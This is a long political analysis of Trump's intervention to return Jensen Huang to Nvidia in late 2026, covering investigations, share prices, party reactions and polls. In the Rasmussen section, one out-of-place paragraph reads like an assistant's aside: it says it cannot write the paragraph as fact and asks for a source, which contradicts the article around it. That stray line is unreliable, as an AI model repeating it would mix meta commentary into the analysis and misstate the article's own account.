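Their new powers will also work better on Nvidia than on officials. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but Trump's appointees would probably decline. Congress can also sue, but that may take years. Trump could also assert privilege over talks with Vance or Blanche, and his claim would be far stronger than it was over talks with a businessman. Nvidia has no such protection, and it needs Congress's goodwill whenever lawmakers write new export rules. The easiest way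 to learn what the government promised the board may therefore be to ask the directors and obtain their minutes. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, has already proposed subpoenaing them.

### What investigators could find

The inquiries may find nothing that hurts Trump. Authorities have not publicly found that Megaspeed broke export rules, and Megaspeed has said it cooperated with US inspections. Mattis, who takes the threat from Chinese intelligence seriously, does not think Jensen Huang was a witting agent of influence even in the worst case. If Alice Huang turns out to have had no intelligence role, Trump will be able to say he stood by an innocent man while others panicked. The public also loses interest in long investigations, and Democrats could look petty if they spend months on a businessman's affair.

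Trump would benefit most from evidence that the government had properly reviewed Huang's return before the vote. A written assessment from the intelligence agencies, completed before 23 November and supporting the return, would answer most of the Times' criticism even if new facts came out later. Records showing that the earlier briefings were short or vague would also help by making his "could have been mentioned" remark believable.

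The investigations would hurt Trump badly if they found that the agencies had advised against the assurance, or that officials had left out something important when they briefed the board. Evidence that prosecutors slowed the Megaspeed case after Huang's return would be at least as serious, because it would suggest that Trump had kept his reported promise of leniency. Any of these findings would concern his own administration's conduct, so he could not blame Huang.

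Mattis thinks the central question is whether Chinese intelligence managed to shape US policy. He argued that spies who target senior executives are more interested in politics than in technical details, because executives have access to those in power and speak with authority. Jensen Huang had argued for looser controls on sales to China, and Trump approved sales of the H200 there in December 2025. Nobody has shown that Alice Huang influenced what he told the president, and Jensen Huang had an obvious commercial reason to want those sales anyway. Barber suggests testing whether Nvidia got special treatment by comparing how officials handled it with how they handled other companies seeking permission to sell advanced chips to China.

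The first briefing, in "late 2025", could have come before or after Nvidia's October donation to the ballroom and the H200 approval on 8 December. Mesa notes that the reporting does not establish whether the briefing preceded the donation. If it preceded both events, Trump accepted the company's money and eased its sales to China after learning that a suspected spy was close to its chief executive. The White House presumably has a record of the date.

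## Trump's exposure to Nvidia's share price

Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day Huang returned, and Trump could claim credit for the rise. This is the best argument that the intervention was good politics, because the gain was large and immediate, and it reached people who had never heard of Megaspeed. Investigations could still hurt Trump in 2027.

### The fall and the recovery

Nvidia's shares closed at $166.19 on 12 November, the day the company announced Huang's resignation (Mawson, 2026, *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*). They fell as much as 14.3% that day but closed only 4.3% down. Most of the loss came later, and by 20 November the price was $125.53, about 28% below the last close before the announcement. The company had by then lost roughly $1.2 trillion in value. An analyst quoted by Mawson puts the total loss at more than 30%, which is slightly too high based on closing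 prices.

Hong (2026) reported in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's value rose from about $3 trillion to about $4 trillion on 23 November. THISDAYLIVE's *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (2026) put the gain at $952 billion. That day the shares recovered about four-fifths of what they had lost since 11 November.

The wider market had been falling too. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell on all seven trading days from 12 to 20 November, its longest losing streak since the pandemic began, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). It closed on 20 November more than 10% below its recent high, a drop investors call a correction. The Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, lost all its gains for 2026.

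The table combines Inquisitr's figures for 20 November with closing figures from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026), the Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Date | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | S&P 500 at close | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
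| 20 November | −14% | −3.7% | −5.3% | 6,910 | Newly listed Anthropic fell about 9%; Trump threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad |
| 23 November | +31% | +4.7% | +6.5% | 7,237 | Huang's return |
| 30 November | +1.4% | +0.6% | +1.4% | 7,345 | Anthropic rose 15.9% |
| 4 December | −7.8% | −1.5% | −2.4% | 7,297 | Weak OpenAI revenue; 6,000 jobs lost in November; Nvidia's late quarterly report |

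The recovery was uneven. AI shares dragged the market down again on 24 November, according to Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). They then rallied, and the week was Wall Street's best since April 2025. By that Friday, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The fall on 4 December would have cut Nvidia's market value by around $300 billion if the company was still worth about $4 trillion.

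Even after that fall, the S&P 500 was 5.6% higher than on 20 November. Trump can fairly tell anyone with a retirement account that they were better off in early December than on the day he told Huang to apologise and return to Nvidia.

### Why one company matters so much

Most index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, so the biggest companies affect the funds' value most. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth something like $60 trillion in November, which would put Nvidia at about 5% of the index just before Huang's return. A 31% rise in a company of that size adds about 1.6% to the index, or a third of that day's gain. Nvidia can also pull the index down. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell even though more of its members rose than fell, and Nvidia contributed most to the decline, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's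 gain* (2026).

Many Americans own a little Nvidia stock without having chosen it, because their employers' retirement plans put their savings into S&P 500 funds. Somebody with $50,000 in such a fund lost about $1,900 on 20 November and gained about $2,300 the following Monday.

Investors had also worried that, without Huang, Nvidia would become more cautious about financing its own customers. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment platform Saxo, told Mawson that Huang was "arguably the biggest salesman for the entire AI ecosystem". If Nvidia stopped funding companies that buy its chips, some of them could not build their data centres, and suppliers of memory, power and buildings would lose orders. Some investors see this financing as a weakness and call it circular, because part of Nvidia's revenue comes from companies it has funded.

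The benefit to Trump was narrower than the headlines implied, because so many Americans own few shares or none. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of families owned shares in 2022, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. Among families in the bottom half by income, only about a third did. The wealthiest tenth of households hold close to 90% of all shares by value, and the poorer half about 1%, according to the Fed.

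Surveys from November fit this pattern. The people with the largest shareholdings told the University of Michigan that their finances had worsened, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*. Yet overall consumer confidence was rising, and it rose again in the Michigan survey's preliminary December results. The Associated Press attributes an earlier slump to high fuel prices from the Iran war. Petrol prices probably mattered more to most households than Nvidia did. Trump therefore helped the already wealthy most, which is awkward for a president whom critics accuse of favouring billionaires.

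### Did Huang's return cause the rally?

According to Madhani and Rugaber's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026), Trump's economic argument was that he had little choice but to act because Huang's absence was sinking the stock market.

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier and better than Wall Street had expected, yet its shares kept falling. The investment bank Bernstein had halved its target for the share price, from $400 to $200, around the time Huang left. "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" its analyst Stacy Rasgon told CNBC (Tangermann, 2026, *If You Bought Nvidia Stock One Year Ago*). When Huang came back, Nvidia rose by 31%, while the technology companies in the S&P 500 as a group rose by 9%. The difference of about 22 percentage points was worth nearly $700 billion. This is a crude measure of the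 effect of Huang's return, and it may well be too low, since Nvidia is a large part of the group and his return probably lifted other companies too.

The argument is much weaker for the market as a whole. AI shares were already selling off on 5 November, a week before Huang resigned, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off* (2026). Over the five trading days to 13 November, Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026).

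The panic of 20 November had several causes. Reuters, cited by Lichtenberg, listed Huang's departure alongside slower data-centre expansion and higher borrowing costs. Three other chip companies, Micron, Broadcom and AMD, fell about as much as Nvidia that day, so the main worry was probably not who ran Nvidia. By the same rough estimate of its weight, Nvidia accounted for only about a fifth of the S&P 500's loss. Trump may have made the panic worse that Friday by threatening a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad.

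The rebound also apparently began before Nvidia's announcement. Betz's *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off* (2026), published by Fox Business at 7:06 on Monday morning, described Nvidia and other AI companies as recovering from the previous week's losses. The prospect of Huang's return could still have caused the rebound, since Trump had publicly asked for it the day before and some investors may have bought shares in the hope that the board would agree. But shares often bounce after a week of panic, and some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway.

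Huang's return therefore explains most of Nvidia's jump and perhaps half of the market's, counting both Nvidia's weight in the market and the rise it prompted in other AI shares. Nobody can measure the effect on other shares precisely. The breakdown may not matter much politically, since few voters will do this arithmetic and the two events happened on the same morning.

Trump's larger claim, that he prevented a crash, needs more scepticism. While Huang was testifying to the Senate on 3 December, Trump posted, "I don't want to be presiding over a Financial Collapse," and vowed not to end up like Herbert Hoover, who was president when the 1929 crash led into the Great Depression. But a correction seldom turns into anything like that. Lichtenberg cites a study by the broker E*Trade of the 14 times since 1983 that the S&P 500 first closed at least 10% below a record. Only five of them became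 bear markets, meaning falls of 20% or more. A crash probably wasn't coming anyway, and Trump can't show that he prevented one.

### The race with China

Trump also argued that losing Huang could end the United States' lead over China in AI. According to Madhani and Rugaber, he worried that a Chinese company might poach Huang.

It seems far-fetched that Huang would have joined a Chinese rival. He had publicly offered to return to Nvidia, most of his fortune is in its shares, and US rules since 2022 have restricted Americans from helping Chinese companies to make advanced chips. The scrutiny he faced over a suspected Chinese spy would also have made such a move unusually hard. The more plausible danger was that Nvidia would design chips more slowly, or fund fewer American data centres, under a less daring leader. That might have mattered over several years, but Nvidia still had its engineers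 and its orders on 13 November.

Huang is also an odd choice as the guardian of America's lead, since he wants to sell chips to China. According to Spiering, he told senators that his ultimate goal was a world dependent on Nvidia's chips, and he defended selling China inferior ones. The argument is that Chinese developers who rely on American hardware have less reason to build up a domestic competitor. Opponents reply that even inferior chips help China train better models. The dispute is partly theoretical for now, because Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China, and its forecast for the next quarter includes no sales of data-centre processors there.

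The Financial Times columnist Edward Luce thinks the China argument has backfired. *D.C. Insider Reveals Why Trump's 'Biggest Gamble' May Not Pay Off* (Latchem, 2026) quotes his column of 1 December, where he wrote that even loyal Republicans struggle to talk about "America First" when Trump "seems to be putting China in front". Trump presented Huang as a weapon against China, but the most memorable fact about the affair is that it involves a suspected Chinese spy. A voter has to accept a fairly subtle theory about technological dependence to see Trump as the tougher side in that argument.

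### What Trump has taken on

Wright warned that Trump had tied himself to Huang and Nvidia, and perhaps to "something as unforgiving as Nvidia's stock price". Presidents have boasted about the stock market before without anyone holding them to a single company's performance. But Trump took personal credit for the return of Nvidia's chief executive, and people can judge that decision by the company's share price every trading day.

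Trump was exposed to the AI industry long before November. Spiering traces Trump's partnership with Huang to their first meeting on 31 January 2025, when cheap and capable Chinese models had just shaken American technology companies. Huang and the investor David Sacks were among the first in the industry to offer Trump a plan for competing with China, which was to remove obstacles to faster development. Trump liked the plan's optimism. A former Trump official told Spiering that the president had "correctly identified that AI was going to drive the economy".

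If that is right, a collapse in AI shares would have hurt Trump whoever ran Nvidia, and rescuing Huang was a way to protect a bet he had already made. This is the most convincing political defence of his decision. He had just lost Congress, and a falling market would have made his last two years harder. A few days of bad press about Huang may have seemed minor by comparison.

On 23 November Trump also took on responsibility for troubles peculiar to Nvidia. On 4 December Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report with the SEC. The market had other worries, including a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below target. AMD fell 8% and Broadcom 7.8%, almost the same as Nvidia, so the industry's problems probably explain most of the drop. But coverage of the day also mentioned Nvidia's late report and Huang's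 hearing. Trump may be blamed for losses that Huang did not cause, just as he took credit for such gains.

Trump hasn't tried to distance himself from Huang. He said he would "personally" not want to lose him, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

Trump's gamble could still succeed. Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of about 75% for its next financial year, and Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere Group, told Mawson that the company's value could double. But Green added that this depends on whether customers can keep paying for data centres. Trump has little influence over that, and he cannot control interest rates. On 4 December investors saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, which would make borrowing for data centres more expensive.

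Trump controls some of the things that move Nvidia's share price. Luce calls Nvidia the AI sector's "central bank" and Trump its "overlord", and says the company's outlook now depends on the president's whims. But tighter export controls would cut Nvidia's potential sales and probably its share price. Trump has claimed credit for that price, so he has a reason to resist tighter controls, even when his own advisers or senators want them. Agreeing to them would hurt the company he rescued, but if he refuses and more chips turn up in China, he will look as if he put Nvidia first.

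## How Democrats and Republicans responded

By 2028 many voters may have forgotten how Nvidia's shares moved on one Monday in November, but they are more likely to remember Trump's part in Huang's return if politicians keep talking about it. Democrats can campaign on it, and Republicans can add to the damage by declining to defend Trump. Since he cannot run again, much of the damage would then fall on the next Republican candidate. That candidate may well be Vance, who helped to lobby the board.

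### Democrats looking to 2028

Within a day of Huang's return, Cooper and Kinnard quoted five Democrats mentioned as possible 2028 presidential candidates: Senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and JB Pritzker of Illinois, and Representative Ro Khanna of California.

Governor Shapiro made the bluntest charge of corruption, linking Huang's return to "the sheer corruption and weakness" of the president. Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, said the pressure on the board had made clear that, to Trump, "making money is more important than America's national security". Gallego feared that other companies would conclude they could evade national security rules to sell more.

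Khanna and Pritzker focused their criticism on favours for the rich. Khanna wrote that people like Huang should not escape export controls or accountability "just because it props up the stock price". Pritzker said that Trump and Vance "will move mountains for tech billionaires" and called Huang's return an example of the greed that voters had just rejected.

The argument about favours will probably last longest, because it is already public knowledge that a very rich man lost his job after a scandal and that the president got it back for him. To prove corruption, Democrats would need evidence of Trump's motive, which nobody has produced. The security argument would weaken if investigators cleared both Huangs. Sacha Haworth, a former aide to Democrats who runs Tech Oversight, told Cooper and Kinnard that the episode reinforced the party's midterm message of a system rigged against ordinary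 Americans. She called the leaders of big technology companies "the most unlikeable men in America", which goes further than her own group's polling.

Khanna's version carries some risk because many voters were glad when share prices recovered. He also represents the Silicon Valley district where Nvidia is based.

Democrats agree more easily about Trump than about AI. Cooper and Kinnard noted that the party has no unified vision for handling AI, and that many ambitious Democrats are still looking for the right message. Governor Shapiro, for example, welcomed a $20 billion Amazon investment in Pennsylvania data centres in 2025, while other Democrats campaigned against such projects. Huang's return let them put those differences aside for a few days. Once they control Congress, they will have to decide how strictly to regulate AI companies and which chips Nvidia may export, and Republicans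 will be able to point out their disagreements.

The Democratic National Committee adopted the episode as a theme on 3 December, the day of Huang's Senate hearing. In its press release *Trump and Vance Meddled in Nvidia Scandal and Risked National Security* (2026), spokesperson Kendall Witmer accused Trump and Vance of doling out "special favors to their billionaire friends" while families struggled with the cost of petrol, groceries and health care. This is a shrewd tactic because it ties a remote story about chips and spies to the prices that voters complain about most.

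The party was less careful with the details. It put Trump's gain on Nvidia stock at "up to $15 million", near the top of a range that starts at about $1 million. It also wrote that Trump had admitted giving the board "enough assurance" that the government would not prosecute Huang over export controls, but only the words "enough assurance" are Trump's.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, has tried to keep attention on the government. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," she said at the hearing, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Crashes Out After Senators Grill Jensen Huang* (2026). She wanted to know why officials had let Nvidia put security at risk for profit. She had also told Politico that Trump's backing did not let Huang or Nvidia "off the hook", a remark that appears in Schwartz (2026), in *How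 do Democrats solve a problem like Jensen Huang?*

### Republican critics

Republicans in Congress have rarely used their oversight powers to question Trump's decisions. But on 23 November, several publicly rejected his administration's assurances about Huang within hours, according to *Sen. John Curtis demands answers on government’s role in Nvidia CEO reinstatement* (2026), The Salt Lake Tribune's reprint of a New York Times report. Others had already spoken up or soon did.

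| Critic | Position | Main objection | Seat next up for election |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cornyn | Senator, Texas | Asked what the finding of "no national security risk" was based on | Leaves in January |
| Don Bacon | Representative, Nebraska | Nvidia should have moved on without Huang | Leaves in January |
| John Curtis | Senator, Utah | Wants to know which officials advised the board, and what they told it | 2030 |
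| Kevin Cramer | Senator, North Dakota | The security risk falls on the military and the public | 2030 |
| Tom Cotton | Senator, Arkansas | China is obtaining advanced chips, and Huang's return resolves nothing | 2032 |
| Pete Ricketts | Senator, Nebraska | Huang's behaviour does not justify reinstatement | 2032 |
| Bill Huizenga | Representative, Michigan | Alice Huang "was, and is, a spy" | 2028 |
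| Newt Gingrich | Former speaker of the House | Congress should investigate a huge national security problem | Holds no office |

Trump punishes disloyal Republicans mainly by backing rivals in their primaries, as he did with Cornyn. He can no longer do that to Cornyn or Bacon, and the other four senators' seats are not up for election until after he leaves office. Huizenga's seat is the only one in the table that voters will fill while Trump is president. These critics were therefore unusually free to speak, and Republicans who face a primary in 2028 may be more cautious. But the senators whose terms run into the 2030s will also be free to vote against him.

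Most Republican critics avoided blaming Trump by name. Curtis asked, "Who in our government weighed in?" on the day Trump told CNBC that he had convinced the board himself. Cornyn did not call for Huang's removal (Mollman, 2026, *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*). The day before the reinstatement, Huizenga disputed Trump's doubts about the espionage story. Gingrich, a close Trump ally, said there was "something profoundly wrong" about Huang's return, but he also blamed "a significant failure in the federal bureaucracy", according to the Reuters analysis in The Straits Times.

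Bacon came closest to a direct attack when he criticised the administration's "inexplicable desire to save Huang". He also wrote that a Chinese spy had compromised Huang, a claim that public evidence does not establish.

Cramer's reaction should worry Trump more than Bacon's or Cornyn's, because Cramer is an ally who is staying in the Senate. He wrote that the chance of a Chinese asset extorting Huang was reason enough not to rehire him, according to ABC News' *Some Republicans condemn Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia after Trump steps in* (2026). He also called on Congress to immediately pass "the strictest export controls possible."

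Trump's supporters in the media were blunter. *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the activist Laura Loomer, usually one of his fiercest defenders, wrote that the decision was "going to blow back on our national security". The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro called the White House's involvement a "political nuclear bomb" that Democrats would exploit. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, asked whether it amounted to nationalising Nvidia. Trump gave that suspicion some support when he said he "would have loved it" if the government had taken a stake in the company, and the DNC repeated the remark.

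Scribner also quotes Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator, who said the incident "smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse". His criticism is weaker evidence of a split, since Romney has opposed Trump for years.

Trump's movement was already dividing before November. Scribner lists quarrels in 2026 over the Iran war, Israel and the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Tucker Carlson had suggested a breakaway faction without Trump. Scribner thinks the Nvidia affair could further erode Trump's standing in the party. That seems likely, but the earlier quarrels make it hard to say how much of any later decline the affair caused.

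### The case for backing Huang

Trump's most prominent defenders were in his own administration. White House communications director Steven Cheung called Huang's return "a great decision", and Attorney General Todd Blanche publicly backed the president. Outside government, Elon Musk had signed the petition for Huang's return.

Vance made the fullest case on 25 November, when reporters questioned him at an air force base in Ohio. "We don't try people in the court of public opinion," he said, according to ABC News' *Vance says Jensen Huang won't need a pardon as scrutiny of Nvidia* (2026). He objected to judging Huang on anonymous reports in the New York Times and said he had seen no evidence of a crime. He added that if such evidence existed, it was up to the authorities to prosecute.

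That is a fair standard for convicting somebody, and Huang's critics have sometimes treated the espionage story as proven. But that standard does not settle whether Huang is a security risk. Vance also said Huang was "under no investigation", although prosecutors were still looking into Nvidia's part in the Megaspeed case.

Vance also made a more practical argument, telling reporters that Nvidia's chips were very important for staying ahead of China and that the affair was "an opportunity for Nvidia to focus on complying with American export controls" (Gooding, 2026, *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales*). Huang has strong reasons to be careful, since he has just lost and regained his job and several committees are watching him, but he has less to fear from breaking the rules if he believes that the president will protect him.

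Trump can also point to the tighter controls on advanced chip exports, which he left in place although Huang's allies had lobbied against them for months, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026). The administration had announced those controls after the affair became public. Keeping them is his best answer to Republicans who think he put Nvidia before the country, because it denied the company something it wanted even as he helped Huang personally. Yet the Post described the return of Huang, who once called being a China hawk "unpatriotic", as a blow to officials who favour a tough line on China.

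Basu reports that some of Huang's allies played on distrust of the intelligence agencies by portraying him as a victim of the "deep state" and anonymous leaks. The argument appealed to Trump, who is still bitter about the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. Many of his voters share that bitterness and may see the case against Huang as another plot, though Loomer's reaction suggests that suspicion of China can be stronger.

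After the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise". He said that if it found nothing important, Congress should let Huang get back to work because he was the "Babe Ruth" of the chip industry. This was a reasonable position for Republicans to rally around. But Trump also mocked senators who had questioned Huang, which was unlikely to make them more willing to help.

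### Vance's position

If Vance runs for president in 2028, he has more to lose from the affair than Trump does. After Huang's closed interview, Khanna told CNN that Vance himself had called Nvidia's board to reassure the directors and persuade them to take Huang back. Khanna said the vice president "has a lot to answer for" (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). Khanna could end up running against Vance, so he has an interest in making the call sound important. But his account is consistent with Huang's public testimony about Vance's offer to the board. Vance's office did not respond to Lotz's questions.

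Democrats have already targeted Huang. The DNC named him beside Trump in the headline of its release and complained that he refused to explain his involvement. Wright thought congressional investigations could hurt both men, according to the summary of his National Review article.

Semafor viewed Vance more favourably, treating Huang's return as a sign of Vance's influence. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Huang’s Return Shows Vance’s Influence* (2026), it contrasted Vance with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose memo had warned of the risks in Huang's affair. Vance's Silicon Valley contacts could also help him raise money for a campaign.

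Rubio is another possible candidate for 2028. Political Wire's *Marco Rubio Quietly Aligns with China Hawks* (2026) cites a 6 December report in The Hill that he was balancing his history as a China hawk against loyalty to the administration. If investigators find that Huang was a serious security risk, Rubio can show that he warned about it, while Vance will have to explain why he vouched for Huang. If they clear Huang and Nvidia prospers, Vance can tell Republicans that he kept his nerve and helped calm the markets.

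Vance could also say he was carrying out the president's wishes. Basu reports that, according to one source who spoke to Axios, Trump pushed harder for Huang's return than Huang did. That defence might satisfy Republican primary voters, but in a general election it would remind voters how closely Vance had worked with an unpopular president.

### Statements, votes and campaign money

Politicians can easily express outrage on social media, so their statements are a weak guide to how they will vote. Congress has often talked tougher about Chinese technology than it has acted. In 2025 the Senate passed a measure requiring chipmakers to serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill that December. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale or ban of TikTok, over Trump's objections, but he repeatedly postponed enforcing it after he returned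 to office.

Cotton has made the most specific commitment, promising that Congress would pass bipartisan export-control bills "one way or the other". These include his Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips end up. But he introduced that bill in May 2025, long before the scandal, so its passage alone would not show that the intervention had hurt Trump politically. Votes for such bills from Republicans who had previously resisted them would be stronger evidence.

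Republican votes will still matter when Democrats control Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, more than Democrats will have on their own. Trump could also avoid a defeat by signing a bill, and his decision to keep the tighter controls suggests he might.

Republicans have already acted in committee. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Huang to testify, and his committee authorised the subpoena for Lutnick. Scott told the hearing that senators of both parties were "of one mind" about national security, but he was talking about chips reaching China. A Republican can vote to stop smuggling without criticising Trump for helping Huang.

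Campaign spending will be a better test than press releases of whether Democrats think the Nvidia affair wins votes. A press release costs little, and in the first three days of December the DNC also attacked Trump over the Epstein files and Vance over the midterm defeat. Advertising is expensive, and candidates usually test a message on voters before paying to broadcast it. Democrats will probably keep using the affair into 2028 if the investigations produce new revelations. If they don't, Democrats have plenty of other criticisms to make of Trump and Vance.

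## What polls found about the reinstatement

Most Americans disapproved of Trump's involvement in Huang's reinstatement. In a survey for The Economist from 27 to 30 November, 60% disapproved, 19% approved and 21% took neither side, according to YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026). The survey sampled 1,633 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 41-point gap.

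Opinion was more negative about Trump's part in Huang's return than about the return itself. About twice as many respondents called the reinstatement a bad idea as called it a good one, but more than three times as many disapproved of Trump's involvement as approved. Some respondents evidently accepted Huang's return, or had no opinion of it, but did not accept the president's role. This fits DeHaven's objection that presidents should not choose chief executives, however good the choice. It is also a problem for Trump's defence, because he could persuade people that Nvidia needed Huang without persuading them that he should have been involved.

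| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 13–16 November | 1,628 adult citizens | Has Huang's affair compromised national security? | 54% yes, 17% no |
| YouGov | 27–30 November | 1,633 adult citizens | Was reinstating Huang a good or bad idea? | "Bad" about twice as common as "good" |
| YouGov | 27–30 November | The same people | Approve of Trump's involvement? | 19% approve, 60% disapprove |
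| Rasmussen Reports | 30 November–1 December | 1,121 likely voters | Was the administration justified in pushing for Huang's return? | 32% yes, 48% no, 21% not sure |

Pollsters finished all of these surveys before Huang's Senate hearing on 3 December and the House committees' release of the transcript of his closed interview. The answers therefore reflect what people had heard about the intervention, and little of what Congress has learned since.

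### Opinion before Trump intervened

The public had largely made up its mind about the affair before Trump took up Huang's cause. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,628 people, 54% said the affair had compromised national security and 17% said it had not, which means about three in four of those with an opinion thought it had. Interviewing ended on 16 November, the day Trump first said he "would not mind" Huang's return, so he had very little influence on the answers.

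The espionage allegation was unproven, so the majority could be wrong. But when the administration was assuring Nvidia's board a week later that Huang posed no threat, most people with an opinion already believed that damage had been done.

Huang had been fairly obscure until then. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people, found that 45% of adults in April said they were not familiar with him. Another 25% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion, while 18% viewed him favourably and 12% unfavourably. So 70% had no real opinion of him in the spring, but by the end of November 79% had an opinion of what Trump had done for him.

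News coverage must account for much of that change, since the story had been on front pages for weeks. But four in five Americans had not necessarily followed it closely. People often answer survey questions about things they have barely heard of, especially when the question names someone they feel strongly about. Somebody who knew nothing about Nvidia's board could still react immediately to the words "Trump's involvement".

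A question without Trump's name avoids that problem but doesn't measure whether backing Huang hurt Trump politically. On the day of the announcement, YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026) told people that Huang was back two weeks after resigning, and asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of Huang's return?" It didn't mention the president, the affair or China. The answers reflect opinions about Huang from people, many of whom had only just learned the news.

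Many people also suspected Trump's motives before he backed Huang's return. In a YouGov survey from 9 to 11 November, 60% said that Trump was using his office for personal gain and 26% said that he was not (*Approval of Trump's handling of his job, the economy, foreign policy*, 2026). Democrats who call the intervention corrupt therefore have a receptive audience, but most of those people already suspected his motives.

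### Rasmussen's milder result

Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal*, published on 4 December, found that 48% of voters thought the administration was not justified in pushing for Huang's return, while 32% thought it was. The report's description of voters as "divided" over Trump's role understates how bad these figures are for him. The 16-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 5 points. That margin is larger than the 3 points for each percentage because anyone who switches sides changes both figures.

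Still, support in this poll was 13 points higher than in the Economist survey and opposition was 12 points lower, although the two were only days apart. Differences of that size are about three times what chance would normally produce, so something about the questions, the people polled or the pollsters must explain them.

One possible explanation for the different results is the wording of the questions. YouGov asked whether people approved of Trump's involvement, while Rasmussen Reports asked whether the Trump administration was justified. The second is an easier standard to meet, because a person can see a good reason for something without liking it. Naming the administration instead of the president may also have drawn a less personal reaction.

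I can't write this paragraph as fact because, as far as I know, Jensen Huang has led Nvidia continuously since co-founding it in 1993. I don't know of any polls about Trump backing his return. If you have a source for one, I can write the paragraph from it.

Earlier questions can also influence answers. YouGov's (2026) list of tables for the late-November survey presumably follows the order of the questionnaire. The question on Trump's involvement comes after questions on whether executive branch officials should be allowed to trade stocks and whether the United States should sell AI technology to China, so some respondents may have had officials' investments or China in mind when they answered. It comes before the questions on whether Huang's return threatened national security and whether replacing him threatened the stock market, so the survey had not yet presented either side's main argument.

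The two pollsters also interviewed different populations. YouGov selects adult citizens from a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, according to its description of the method for an earlier Economist survey (YouGov, 2025). It weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, race, education, party identification, past votes and other traits. Adult citizens include many people who seldom vote, while Rasmussen Reports interviewed likely voters, by telephone and online.

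The undecided share was 21% in both polls, so the difference between them cannot come from occasional voters paying less attention and having fewer opinions. The polls differ only in how many respondents backed the intervention and how many opposed it. Likely voters might be friendlier to Trump than other citizens, but a 13-point difference in his favour would be surprising, since they had just given Democrats both houses of Congress.

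Rasmussen's usual lean towards Republicans and the softer wording of its question probably explain most of the difference between the polls. The Economist survey is the better guide to any political damage to Trump because it asked about him. Depending on the wording and who was asked, about half to 60% of people opposed what he did, and no more than a third supported it.

### The gap between the intervention and the president

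Trump is unpopular, so a bad result on almost any question about him is unsurprising. A fairer test is whether the intervention was less popular than he was. In the same Economist survey, 37% approved of his performance as president and 60% disapproved (Stanton, 2026, *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss*).

| Late-November Economist/YouGov survey | Approve | Disapprove | Neither | Net approval |
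|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance as president | 37% | 60% | 3% | −23 |
| Trump's involvement in the reinstatement | 19% | 60% | 21% | −41 |

Trump's net approval was 18 points lower on the intervention because fewer people approved, while the share who disapproved was the same. The intervention lacked support from people who otherwise support him.

While 37% of adults approved of Trump's performance, 19% approved of his intervention for Huang. Even if everyone who approved of the intervention also approved of Trump, they would make up only about half of his supporters. The rest, at least 18% of all adults, either disapproved of the intervention or would not take a side. Republicans must make up much of this group, since 82% of them approved of his performance, compared with 26% of independents and 6% of Democrats.

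Half of Trump's own side did not say they approved, even after he had explained himself on television for nearly an hour and the market had soared. This is informative because supporters usually give a president the benefit of the doubt, especially on a complicated subject where they have no strong view of their own. Other supporters apparently shared the discomfort of politicians such as Cramer and activists such as Loomer.

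The result resembles that of the September survey in which 19% of likely voters approved of Trump's AI policy and 52% disapproved. Approval of the intervention was no lower, but disapproval was 8 points higher and fewer people were unsure. The comparison is rough because the two surveys sampled different populations and probably came from different pollsters, but it suggests that people found a favour for one billionaire easier to object to than a policy.

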